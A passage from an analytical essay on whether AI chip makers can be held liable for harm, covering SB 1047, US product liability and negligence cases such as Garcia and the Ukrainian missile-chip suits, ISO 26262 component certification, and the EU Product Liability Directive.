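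The word "causing" fits a chip that fails, but the definition of "critical harm" mostly doesn't cover the harm that results. Suppose a silent fault in a hospital's computers leads doctors to miss tumours in 60 patients, who die. This involves no weapon or cyberattack, and probably nothing that resembles a crime, so it would have to qualify as another grave harm of comparable severity. A security flaw that let an attacker take over a power company's AI model might qualify more easily. A legislator worried about defective chips would do better to write a rule about defects than to borrow a definition written for weapons and cyberattacks.

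The phrase "materially enabling" would cover misuse, but its meaning for chips is very uncertain. If it included everything the harm depended on, it would include every chip involved, the memory and the electricity supply. It could be narrowed by analogy with SB 1047's exclusion for public information, so that a chip would not materially enable a harm if the buyer could easily have got the same computing power elsewhere. Selling eight AI chips to somebody who used them to run a stolen model would then not count, because almost anyone can rent that many. Selling 32,000 might count, because very few companies could supply them.

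But the California Legislature limited that exclusion by not counting information from another covered model as available elsewhere, so a developer could not excuse itself by pointing to a rival's model. If a chip maker likewise couldn't point to a rival's chips, the exclusion would almost never apply, because the attacker's alternative would be to use ordinary processors. If it could point to them, the exclusion would cover nearly every small sale, and Nvidia might even argue that a buyer of 32,000 chips could have gone to AMD. The drafters would have to specify whether rivals' chips count, because the word "materially" doesn't settle that.

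Under the shutdown requirement, a developer had to be able to shut down training and the models it controlled. A chip maker usually controls none of its chips after sale, so it could comply with a similar rule by doing nothing. For the rule to have any effect, the law would also have to require a remote switch in the chip, which is a much bigger demand than the wording suggests.

To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risk. These factors would not have been conclusive.

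A chip maker could produce good evidence of this kind about defects, such as its test programme, its record of attacks on the firmware and its estimates of silent faults based on chips in use. Even extensive factory tests would be nearly worthless as evidence about misuse. The court would need to see which buyers the maker had checked, what warning signs it had noticed and which orders it had refused. Comparing the maker with similar companies would help little, because so few sell these chips. If none of them checked its buyers beyond what the law already required, none would look worse than the others.

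So SB 1047's duty, applied to chip makers, amounts to making good chips and being careful about whom they sell them to. A legislator could write the first requirement more clearly, and the bill's wording hardly describes the second.

### Does a statute like this add to negligence law?

Negligence law already requires reasonable care, so it is unclear whether SB 1047 would have changed anything for developers. The bill's text offers support for both views.

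People who think the bill mostly restated existing law can point to its vocabulary. "Reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" come from negligence law, and a court hearing an ordinary lawsuit over a harmful model would probably look at much the same evidence as the four items above. The California Legislature also made the new duties "cumulative" with existing ones, so developers' duties under other laws still applied. On this view, a careless developer could face a lawsuit after a disaster with or without SB 1047, and the bill only stated in advance what a court would expect.

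On the other side, a negligence claim normally requires somebody to have suffered harm, whereas SB 1047 would have required protocols, audits and shutdown capability before anything went wrong. The Attorney General could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety even if nobody had been hurt. Without the bill, a developer might successfully argue that it owed no duty to strangers whom a criminal attacked with its model. The bill's words "materially enabling" would have placed such harm within the duty.

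The second view seems stronger for the bill as a whole, although the central sentence on its own is close to a restatement. It is stronger still for the newer laws, which mainly require developers to publish and report information that negligence law would not ordinarily make them disclose. The New York State Senate text gives injured people no new right to sue, but if a developer ignored its own published framework, that framework could give them useful evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

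If a statutory duty only restates negligence law, the public loses little protection when the statute leaves out chip makers, because they still have whatever duties ordinary law imposes. If it adds to negligence law, legislators have so far chosen to impose the addition on developers and not on chip makers. Either way, the omission does not give chip makers immunity. New York's law, like SB 1047, provides that its duties do not relieve "any party" of obligations under other law, and "any party" includes a company that sold the chips.

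## Could a court hold a chip maker liable today?

If a faulty AI chip injured somebody, an American court could hold the chip maker liable under product liability law, although the injured person might struggle to prove what went wrong. If the chip worked properly and somebody used it to build or run a harmful AI system, a claim against the chip maker would probably fail. Two recent disputes resemble this second situation. A mother in Florida sued Google partly because it had supplied chips to a chatbot company, and Ukrainian civilians sued four American technology companies over chips in Russian missiles. State law governs most of these claims, so a claim that fails in Texas might survive in Florida.

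### The rule for suppliers of components

American courts often start from section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarised the law on components. The summary has no force of its own, but many state courts follow it. Florida's version appears in the main ruling in the Google case, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). A component supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in either of these situations:

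- The component was defective, and it caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The rule on defective components would cover a chip that miscalculates. Liability is strict, so a patient whose tumour went unnoticed would not need to show that the chip maker tested carelessly. Lawyers would ordinarily call a damaged circuit a manufacturing defect, because the chip differs from its design. But the patient would have to show that this particular chip made an error on this particular scan, and that the hospital would otherwise have found the tumour in time. That could be very hard if the fault was silent, since even the manufacturer often can't reproduce the error.

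The supplier of a sound component is liable only if it helped design the dangerous product that contains it. Suppose a factory sells ordinary switches, and one customer builds them into a heater that catches fire because its casing is too small. The switch maker is normally not liable. The American Law Institute explains in its commentary that a supplier would otherwise have to examine every customer's product and second-guess companies that are already responsible for it. An AI chip is a similar general-purpose part, since it might train a weather model or a chatbot.

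A supplier is not necessarily liable just because it works closely with a customer. In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), a company had designed car seats together with the car maker Saturn. A federal court in Florida held that this alone did not amount to substantial participation in integrating the seats into the cars, since most components are meant to work inside a finished product. By that standard, Nvidia could publish software for AI developers, and probably help a customer get its servers running, without becoming responsible for the customer's model. It would run a greater risk of liability if it helped decide how the model should behave.

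The buyer's expertise also protects the supplier. Suppliers must normally warn about dangers that users would not recognise, but a chemical company doesn't have to tell a paint manufacturer that solvent burns. AI developers know far more than chip makers about what their models might do, so a claim that Nvidia should have warned OpenAI about large models would probably fail. This defence would not cover a fault that only the chip maker knew about, such as a bad batch that had already failed in other data centres. It also rests on the assumption that the buyer will use its knowledge to keep other people safe, which a criminal group with plenty of expertise may not intend to do.

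It isn't clear that a chip is a component of the model it trains, and a chip maker's lawyers would surely raise this point. A car seat stays in the finished car, but a developer can sell its chips after training and keep the model. In that respect, the chip is more like a machine tool in a car factory, and toolmakers don't ordinarily count as suppliers of car components. A chip that runs the model is more plausibly a component, because the model can't answer without it.

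*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the Journal of Tort Law, uses the law on components and raw materials to work out who should be liable for harm from AI. It proposes weighing each party's expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, where the system is in use, whether the supplier should foresee particular uses and risks, and how far each party took part in the outcome. Most of these factors favour a chip maker that only sells chips. It knows less about the model than the developer does, and the developer can test the model before release. The chip maker can foresee that someone will misuse AI, but usually not which customer or how. This assessment changes if the chip maker also works on the model.

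### How much Google's chips mattered in *Garcia*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the app's developer), its two founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true and decide only whether they could support a legal claim.

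Google had several connections to the app. The founders had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA, and Garcia alleged that Google's staff had invented and first built the model behind Character.AI. Google Cloud later supplied Character Technologies with computing power, including graphics processors and TPUs, which are AI chips that Google designs. In return, Google received a convertible note, which is a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal to license its model to Google, which rehired the founders.

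In deciding whether Google had supplied a component, Judge Conway relied on the allegation that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. She wrote that Google would not have been a component supplier if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public.

The judge considered the chips when assessing whether Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Garcia alleged that Google's cloud was necessary to build and maintain the app, and that without Google's processors it "wouldn't be a product". The judge thought this level of involvement supported the claim. But the alleged defect was the language model's humanlike behaviour, which did not come from any circuit in Google's processors.

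The hardware was evidence of how closely Google had worked with Character Technologies. The model was both the component and the source of the defect, so a company that supplied only the chips could not have met the same test on these facts. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, gave the hardware more weight. In *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, he told Law360 it was historic that Google could be liable for supplying the app's "digital infrastructure". Google denied that it had created, designed or managed any component of the app.

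Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* lists the model's origin and Google's intellectual property alongside Google's cloud partnership. Sayidali's *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* likewise counts hardware as one of four kinds of allegation behind the component claim. Sayidali warns that AI suppliers may face this kind of liability when they customise a component and help to integrate it. An ordinary chip sale involves much less customisation and integration.

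The hardware mattered more to Garcia's claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. She had to allege that Character Technologies had committed a wrong, that Google actually knew about it, and that Google gave substantial assistance. Generic, routine business services do not count as substantial assistance, but Judge Conway distinguished Google's services because Google offered them only to highly sophisticated parties and adapted them to Character Technologies' needs. A company that sells AI chips by the ten thousand might fit much of that description.

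However, a chip maker would usually lack the required knowledge. According to the complaint, Google employees had studied the dangers of its language models and written internal reports about them. The judge thought this could show that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. She also cited earlier cases in which courts had held that ignoring warning signs of fraud did not prove a bank actually knew about it. In another case, a bank's investigators had looked into a fraudster's accounts and quickly found unusual activity, which was enough to support a claim of actual knowledge at the same early stage of the lawsuit. A chip maker would be in a similar position if its compliance staff had investigated a buyer and concluded that it was a front.

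The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied a broad negligence rule, under which people owe a duty when their activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harming others and they can control that risk. Judge Conway held that releasing the app to the public could meet this standard. Sayidali notes that Florida's threshold is low and that states differ.

Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what Google had done and no appeals court reviewed the component ruling. It remains one trial judge's decision about untested allegations. Other courts may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

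### Chips in Russian missiles

The Ukrainian lawsuits raise the question of misuse more directly, because the chips apparently worked. On December 10, 2025, dozens of plaintiffs filed five suits in Dallas against Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and Mouser Electronics, a distributor of electronic parts, according to Curriden's *Lawsuits* (2025). Russian missile and drone attacks had injured the plaintiffs or killed their relatives. AMD also makes AI chips, but these suits concern microchips, processors and programmable devices inside weapons.

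One of the attacks hit Okhmatdyt, Kyiv's largest children's hospital, on July 8, 2024, during a barrage that killed at least 42 people across Ukraine. A plaintiff told the Kyiv Independent that six children were still undergoing procedures when the explosion happened, and that she needed three months to recover. The type of missile that struck the hospital could not be made or fired without American electronics, including parts from Intel and Texas Instruments, according to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

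The plaintiffs alleged that the companies sold chips to third parties that they knew or should have known were supplying Russia, so the plaintiffs did not need to claim direct sales. They argued that the companies failed to screen distributors properly despite warnings from government agencies, forensic investigators and journalists. *Ukrainian citizens file five lawsuits against US chipmakers* (Kohanets, 2025) quotes the phrase "deliberate ignorance" from the accusations. Intel replied that it did no business in Russia, had suspended shipments there after the war began, and held its distributors to the same export rules it followed.

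The companies had the cases moved to federal court, where Judge Sidney Fitzwater would hear them as one. In February 2026 the plaintiffs dropped their objection to the move. *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court* (Curriden, 2026) reports that their lawyer, Mikal Watts, said they had learned that the federal government had told Texas Instruments, Intel and AMD that their practices did not comply with export law. Watts gave no details, so this remains one side's claim. If the plaintiffs can prove it, they will have much better evidence than general news reports about chips in missiles.

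Curriden's *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed* (2026) describes why the companies asked the judge to dismiss the case. They argued that federal export law preempted (overrode) any claim under Texas law, that Texas law did not make them responsible for other people's crimes, and that nobody had shown whose chips were in which missile. Chips from many companies and countries have turned up in Russian weapons, and Russia could buy some of them legally before the United States tightened its export rules in 2022.

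The plaintiffs answered that negligence law has always covered foreseeable harm and compared the case to lawsuits against companies that ignored red flags about opioid buyers. They also pointed out that the export control statute expressly does not limit other legal remedies.

At the hearing on May 19, Robert Julian, for the plaintiffs, argued that the companies had failed to take ordinary care. Judge Fitzwater asked, "How do we know what ordinary care is?" Julian replied, "Expert testimony and common sense" (Curriden 2026, *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*). This was a reasonable answer for a trial lawyer, since juries in negligence cases often hear experts on what a careful company would have done. But a chip maker deciding whether to ship an order next week can't know what a jury will later decide. Julian also pointed to a more definite standard in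 federal export rules, which he argued already directed the companies to know their customers and look for red flags.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the suits were filed too late. Texas allows two years to sue, and the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the war had paused that period.

On July 1, Judge Fitzwater rejected the preemption argument but dismissed the claims, as Curriden reported in *Judge* (2026). The judge found that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged cause in fact, which requires that each company's conduct was a substantial factor in the injuries and that the injuries would not have happened without it. The judge gave the plaintiffs another chance to plead their claims, according to Brewer (2026).

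Causation is harder to prove than it may seem. The Senate committee's finding suggests that the missiles depended on American chips in general, but it does not show that a missile depended on one company's chips, or that those chips reached Russia because the company was careless. For example, Texas Instruments might have vetted a distributor badly, but the chip in the missile might have come from a stockpile that Russia had bought lawfully years earlier. The Kyiv Independent describes the parts as having unique markings. If investigators can use these to trace a recovered chip through a particular distributor, the plaintiffs might be able to prove part of the causal link.

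In August, the companies filed a renewed motion, arguing that the new version of the complaint had not fixed its defects (Brewer, 2026). At a hearing on November 6, the judge asked what duty the companies had under Texas law and seemed hesitant to accept that chip makers must prevent their parts from ending up in Russian missiles (Brewer, 2026). The hearing ended without a decision on the motion.

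A ruling that the defendants owed the Ukrainians no duty would be worse for future plaintiffs than the July dismissal. Plaintiffs can fill a gap in causation with better evidence, but if the law imposes no duty, they would have to persuade a higher court or the Texas legislature to create one.

AI chip makers would find it harder to argue, as a lawyer for Texas Instruments did in the case in May, that nobody knew how their products had reached the wrong hands. A data-centre chip costs far more than the parts in a missile, and a few large companies buy most data-centre chips, so the maker has a better chance of knowing who the customer is.

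### The suit against Ubiquiti

On August 11, 2026, seven Ukrainian civilians brought a similar case in New York against Ubiquiti, an American maker of networking equipment. They accuse the company of doing too little to keep its long-range radio equipment away from Russian drone operators, who allegedly used it to attack civilians. *U.S. Tech Company Ubiquiti Sued*, a statement from the plaintiffs' law firm, DiCello Levitt, describes a drone strike that killed an energy worker as colleagues tried to rescue him. The plaintiffs want more than $75 million, according to Out-Law News' *Ukrainians sue US manufacturer over use of tech by Russian drone ‘hunters’*. TechRadar's *Ubiquiti sued by Ukrainian families* reported early on that Ubiquiti had not commented and that no American or European authority had charged it with anything.

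The first claim in DiCello Levitt's complaint, *Kovalenko et al. v. Ubiquiti Inc* (2026), is negligent entrustment. The traditional example is lending a car to an obviously drunk friend. The lender is liable for being careless, so the injured person doesn't have to prove that the lender wanted an accident. The claim is harder to make against a manufacturer that sells through distributors, because the manufacturer never handed anything to the person who did the damage. The Ukrainian plaintiffs in Texas made a similar argument about known violent actors and face the same difficulty.

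The plaintiffs also claim that the equipment's design was defective, and they want the court to make Ubiquiti add a way to disable unauthorised devices remotely, according to Kurs' *Ukrainians sue tech company over use of its equipment by Russian army*. If a court accepted that a product can be defective because its maker can't switch it off, plaintiffs could make the same claim about AI chips. But a chip maker that added a remote switch would find it harder to argue that it could not have prevented harm done with its chips.

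Littler's *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War* suggests that the case may signal more technology lawsuits over the war. That seems likely, since lawyers can reuse much of the argument against other suppliers, but it is little indication of whether those lawsuits will succeed.

### Three Supreme Court limits on liability for helping

An injured person could argue that a chip maker helped the wrongdoer, rather than that it was careless. Three recent Supreme Court decisions make this difficult, although each concerned a different law and none involved chips.

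In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The companies knew that the group's supporters used their platforms, and the family argued that they did too little to remove them. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the companies had not knowingly given substantial assistance to the attack. They had treated Islamic State's supporters much like other users. But the Court left room for a different result if a company provided routine services in an unusual way or sold a terrorist group something especially dangerous.

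Mexico's government made a similar argument against American gun makers in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). It alleged that the companies knew some dealers were illegally supplying drug cartels, kept selling to them through wholesalers, and designed certain guns to appeal to cartel members. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies, because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the gun makers had helped with, and because failing to police independent dealers was not the same as joining in their crimes.

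A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over criminals' use of their guns, so Mexico had to prove that the companies it sued had aided and abetted lawbreaking. No such statute protects chip makers. The decision would make it harder to accuse a chip maker of helping a criminal, but it would not prevent an ordinary negligence claim.

In *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026), music companies sued the internet provider Cox, whose customers shared songs illegally. They relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices and argued that Cox had kept repeat offenders online for their subscription money while cutting off customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). The appeal court ordered the damages recalculated, and the Supreme Court then threw out the remaining basis for Cox's liability,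 according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

The Supreme Court held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". The copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Cox, the internet provider, had done neither. AI chips, like internet access, have many lawful uses. Under the same test, a chip maker would not be liable, even if it had received thousands of warnings about a customer, as long as it had not encouraged the misuse or designed the chip for it.

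But *Cox* is a copyright decision, and state courts do not have to apply it to deaths and injuries. A state court could decide that a company was negligent if it ignored 163,000 warnings about poisoned water. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that all the justices agreed on the outcome, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that other forms of liability for helping an infringer should survive.

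### From the chip sale to the injury

Suppose a start-up buys 32,000 AI chips and uses them for 90 days to train a model with poor safeguards. A criminal uses the model to break into a water company's control system, and 60 people die. Their families sue the chip maker for negligence. To win, they must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

**Duty.** Companies ordinarily do not have to protect strangers from other people's crimes. There are exceptions, and under Florida's broad approach the families could argue that selling so much computing power to an unknown start-up created a foreseeable risk. The chip maker would reply that it could not control the risk once the chips had left, which is quite a strong reply for a normal sale. The defendants in *Garcia* had allegedly released the dangerous app themselves, whereas this chip maker only sold chips. In Texas, the questions at the November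 hearing suggest that the families might not get even this far.

**Breach.** If the chip maker owed a duty, the families would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care. They probably could if it had shipped chips to an empty office after its own sales staff raised concerns, but probably not if it had sold them to a real company for a plausible commercial purpose. The families could use export rules as evidence of what careful sellers check, and Judge Fitzwater's decision that federal law did not preempt the Ukrainians' claims would help them do so. But those rules mainly concern foreign buyers and national security, and give much less guidance about selling to an American start-up that plans to train an unsafe model in Ohio.

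**Causation.** It isn't enough that the developer used the defendant's chips. The families have to show that more careful behaviour by the chip maker would have prevented the deaths, and this involves three separate links:

1. With proper checks, the chip maker would have refused the sale, and the start-up could not have obtained enough computing power elsewhere.
2. Without those chips, the start-up would not have produced the model in time for the attack.
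3. Without the model, the criminal could not have carried out the attack.

Suppose that the defendant supplied a quarter of the chips and a rival supplied the rest. If the defendant had refused, the start-up would have had 24,000 chips. The same computation would have taken:

90 days × 32,000 ÷ 24,000 = 120 days

The refusal would have delayed the model by a month, which might have saved nobody unless the attack had to happen within that month. The families would have a much better argument if the defendant was the only company able to supply 32,000 chips, but they would still need to address the possibility that the start-up could have rented them.

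The families can trace the chips more easily than the Ukrainians, who have to recover them from wreckage, because a compute provider may have records of which machines the developer used. But it is harder for the families to show that the chips caused the harm. A missile does its damage directly, whereas the criminal might still have broken into the water company using another model or none.

The families must also show that the harm was connected closely enough to the sale for the law to hold the seller responsible. A deliberate crime by someone else can break this connection, though usually not if the defendant should have expected that kind of crime. Here, both the careless start-up and the criminal come between the chip maker and the deaths.

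The families could easily show **damage**, because 60 people died. Businesses that lost sales while the water was off but suffered no physical damage would have a harder time, since many states do not let people recover purely financial losses through negligence claims. Plaintiffs who won might also collect only part of their damages from the chip maker. If the total damages were $600 million and the jury gave the chip maker 2% of the blame, it would owe $12 million in a state where each defendant pays only its own share.

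Most claims of this kind would probably fail for lack of evidence on causation. A clear warning about the buyer could help the families prove duty and breach, but it would not show what the buyer would have done if the chip maker had refused to sell.

### Facts that would strengthen the claim

A few additional facts could change the outcome considerably.

| What the families could prove | How it would help | What they would still need |
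|---|---|---|
| The chip maker's engineers helped to design or train the model | Supports a component claim, and may show knowledge of the danger | Evidence that this joint work contributed to the dangerous behaviour |
| An official or employee warned that the buyer was planning an attack, and the company shipped anyway | Makes the harm foreseeable and the sale hard to defend as reasonable | Evidence that the buyer could not easily have gone elsewhere |
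| No rival or compute provider could have supplied the chips in time | Closes the largest gap in causation | A reason why the chip maker should have refused |
| The chip maker could switch the chips off and knew about the attack beforehand | Shows control over the risk | A court willing to impose a duty to use the switch |
| The chip maker adapted or advertised the chips for a crime | Suggests intent, and might satisfy even the test in *Cox* | Proof that the chips contributed to the actual crime |

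These facts help the families much more in combination. Suppose a chip maker's engineers spend six months helping a developer train a model, and one of them reports that the model will explain how to disable water treatment. The managers ignore the report and send more chips. The families could argue that the company substantially participated in making a defective product, knew about the defect and continued to help. The chip maker would be in much the same position as Google allegedly was in *Garcia*, and its lawyers would have trouble describing it as the seller of a general-purpose part.

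Joint engineering alone is weaker evidence. A chip maker might help a developer make training 20% faster without learning anything about the model's behaviour. Under *Bearint*, a court could treat this as ordinary work to fit a component into a customer's product. The families would want emails, test results and meeting notes that connected the engineers to the dangerous feature. They would normally get these documents only if their case survived a motion to dismiss, which is one reason these early rulings matter so much.

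## How are components certified when their final use is unknown?

Suppliers to the car industry have to work out much of what is expected of them before they sell anything, whereas a court decides this after an injury. A company may spend years designing a processor for driver-assistance systems before it finds out which cars will use it.

### Assumptions of use in car safety

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes ISO 26262 as the car industry's de facto standard for the safety of electronics, adapted from the more general IEC 61508. A company that follows it should end up with a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the safety requirements are complete and the product meets them.

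A chip designer can't finish that argument alone, because the danger from a fault depends on the car. A frozen processor is a nuisance if it runs the radio and may kill someone if it runs the brakes. ISO 26262 therefore lets a supplier develop a part as a "safety element out of context", in roughly these steps:

1. The supplier imagines a system that would use the part and writes down its assumptions about that system.
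2. It works out what the part must do to be safe if those assumptions are true.
3. It designs and tests the part against these requirements, and an outside assessor may check the work.
4. It gives the assumptions to the buyer, usually in a safety manual.
5. The carmaker compares each assumption with the real car. If one is false, the carmaker changes the car, asks for a different part, or shows that the difference is harmless.

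The resulting certificate is a promise that the part will do what the supplier claims if the car meets the assumptions. The assessor checks the part, and the carmaker has to prove that the car meets the assumptions.

Nvidia already has its car chips assessed this way. In 2020 the German inspection company TÜV SÜD assessed the Xavier processor against ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles.

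Suppose a supplier designs an AI chip that finds pedestrians in camera images so that the car can brake. It assumes that the braking function will need the strictest of the standard's four safety levels. The usual target at that level is fewer than 10 dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours for the whole function, including the camera and the brakes. The supplier assumes that the carmaker will allow the chip 3 of those 10. Its engineers expect 400 potentially dangerous faults per billion hours, and the chip's self-tests catch 98.5% of them:

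faults left = 400 × (1 − 0.985) = 6 per billion hours

This is twice the allowance. The supplier could improve the chip, or it could assume that the carmaker will add a second, simpler chip that catches at least half of the remaining faults in time. With that assumption, the figure falls to 3. A carmaker that left out the second chip would still have a certified part, but its braking system would be less safe than the supplier calculated.

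The carmaker would typically receive these documents:

| Document | What the carmaker learns from it |
|---|---|
| Safety manual | The assumptions, including the second chip, the temperature range and how often to run the self-tests |
| Failure analysis | Each kind of fault, its estimated rate and the share that the self-tests catch |
| Assessment report | Which version of the chip the assessor checked, and against which requirements |
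| Errata list | Known design mistakes and how to work around them |

This evidence is less useful in another industry. *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) examines what a maker of aircraft electronics gains by buying a small processor that complies with ISO 26262, the car standard. The maker gets well-organised information about known faults and design changes. But ISO 26262 doesn't define the production quality requirements expected in aviation, and doesn't oblige the chip maker to record how its products have performed in cars. A data-centre operator that bought a car chip would have similar gaps to fill.

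A car can also hit someone when no chip has failed, for example because the neural network running on the chip misses a pedestrian in low sun. A sister standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Suppliers can use assumptions here too. According to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), the supplier records the conditions known to make its part perform badly, what happens then, and its assumptions of use. The carmaker must then establish that the assumptions hold for the whole vehicle. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but excludes deliberate abuse.

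The list of assumptions can omit an important one even if every assumption on it is true. Following a standard's procedure for finding assumptions doesn't prove that the procedure found them all, and *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends an explicit argument that the list is complete. An auditor would then check whether the manufacturer has thought through how people will use the product, and whether the supplier has thought through how the manufacturer will install the part.

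### When a component maker must pay under EU law

ISO 26262 is voluntary, though few carmakers would buy a braking chip without it. The European Union's new product liability law is compulsory. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. (The original text had December 9, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.)

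Liability is strict, and a component maker must pay if three things are true:

- The component was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.
- The manufacturer of the finished product installed or connected it, or agreed to somebody else doing so.
- The component made the finished product defective.

The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the companies can divide the cost between themselves afterwards. A contract between them can't reduce what the injured person receives. This is close to the American rule on defective components, but the directive makes it much easier to prove a claim about something as obscure as a chip.

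A patient whose tumour went unnoticed would first ask the court to order the chip maker to disclose its test records. If the chip maker refused, the court would presume the chip was defective. If it complied but the technology made proof excessively difficult, the patient would only have to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the harm. The chip maker could then try to prove the opposite.

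The directive also contains recitals, which are explanatory notes that help courts interpret it. According to the recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text of the same law before its official publication, a court may find a product defective because it comes from the same production series as one already proven defective. That could help the patient a great deal if the chip came from a bad batch, but it would help less with scattered silent faults, because most chips in the series would be sound.

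The directive compensates only people, and only for some losses:

| What a faulty chip causes | Can anyone claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient dies because hospital software misses a tumour | Yes |
| A home computer destroys a family's photographs | Yes, if nobody used the files for work |
| A fire destroys a cloud company's servers | No, because the servers are business property |
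| An error ruins a developer's training run | No, because the data are professional |
| A water company loses a week's revenue | No, because the loss is purely financial |

Much of what American AI laws count as critical or catastrophic harm therefore falls outside it. If an AI failure killed 60 people and did $2 billion of damage to a power company, the families could claim under it, but the power company would have to rely on its contracts or on other national law.

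### The chip maker's defences

A component maker doesn't have to pay if it proves that the fault was in the finished product's design or in the instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. For example, if a server builder specifies a memory chip that works only up to 85°C and then designs a case that reaches 100°C, the memory maker would have a good defence. A safety manual that clearly stated the temperature limit would help prove it.

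A chip maker can't make a bad chip acceptable by listing everything that might go wrong with it. According to the European Union's recitals, warnings aren't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. An assumption such as "the software will detect wrong answers" might be a sensible way for two companies to divide the work, or an attempt to shift the blame for poor manufacturing. A court would have to decide how much safety the public could expect from the finished system, and whether the problem was the chip or the missing software check.

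A chip maker can also escape liability by proving that the defect probably appeared after sale. For silent faults, this defence could depend on whether the cause is heavy use, as ByteDance's engineers think, or manufacturing, as Google's believe. A manufacturing weakness would undermine the defence, since the defect would have existed when the chip was sold even though it produced no errors until a year later.

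The defence is narrower for firmware. As long as a chip maker can supply updates, the law treats the product as still under the maker's control, and the maker remains responsible for defects in that software or for missing security updates. The maker is not responsible if it supplied an update that the owner didn't install.

The last important defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A chip maker might argue that its factory tests couldn't have found a particular silent fault. However, the legal standard is what the most advanced accessible knowledge would have revealed, so the defence would probably fail if a longer test could have found the fault, even if that test was inconvenient or expensive.

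A claim requires a defect, so none of this makes a chip maker liable merely because a criminal's data centre uses its chips. The recitals count some misuse as foreseeable, such as a machine operator losing concentration. But they describe foreseeable use in terms of lawful and readily predictable behaviour, and training a model to attack water companies is unlawful.

If an attacker uses a security flaw in the chip to take over a hospital's AI system, the chip maker can't reduce its liability by pointing to the attacker. Under European Union law, a third party's actions don't reduce liability when a defect also caused the damage. The result for the chip maker would be the opposite if the criminal had committed the same act with a chip they bought.

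The patient also has less need to establish whether a chip is a component of the model it trains, because the directive counts any movable item as a product, including the chip itself. The patient would still have to link the missed tumour to an error during training, which could be very difficult months later.

### How many countries have adopted it

Each country has to write a directive into its national law. Until a country does, an injured person there generally can't use the new rules against a private company, although courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

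In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three of the 27 member states as having put the directive into national law: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in November, listed only Hungary and Croatia. Reed Smith is probably right about Lithuania, since it gives the act's number and the date parliament adopted it.

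Germany published its law on October 27 (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026), bringing the total to at least four. Ireland had not even published a draft by December 4 (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026), although its government said it would meet the December 9 deadline.

The German law goes further than the directive by letting courts order companies that nobody has sued, including suppliers, to disclose evidence. A patient could sue only the hospital's software company and still obtain the chip maker's test records, though the chip maker could refuse to reveal trade secrets. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, whereas Germany mostly keeps it. A chip maker could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same defect.

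### Security rules for processors

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements that apply before anyone is harmed. They cover "products with digital elements", which include hardware and software, and how manufacturers deal with weaknesses discovered later. The Act entered into force on December 10, 2024, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, but most of the duties start later. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state.

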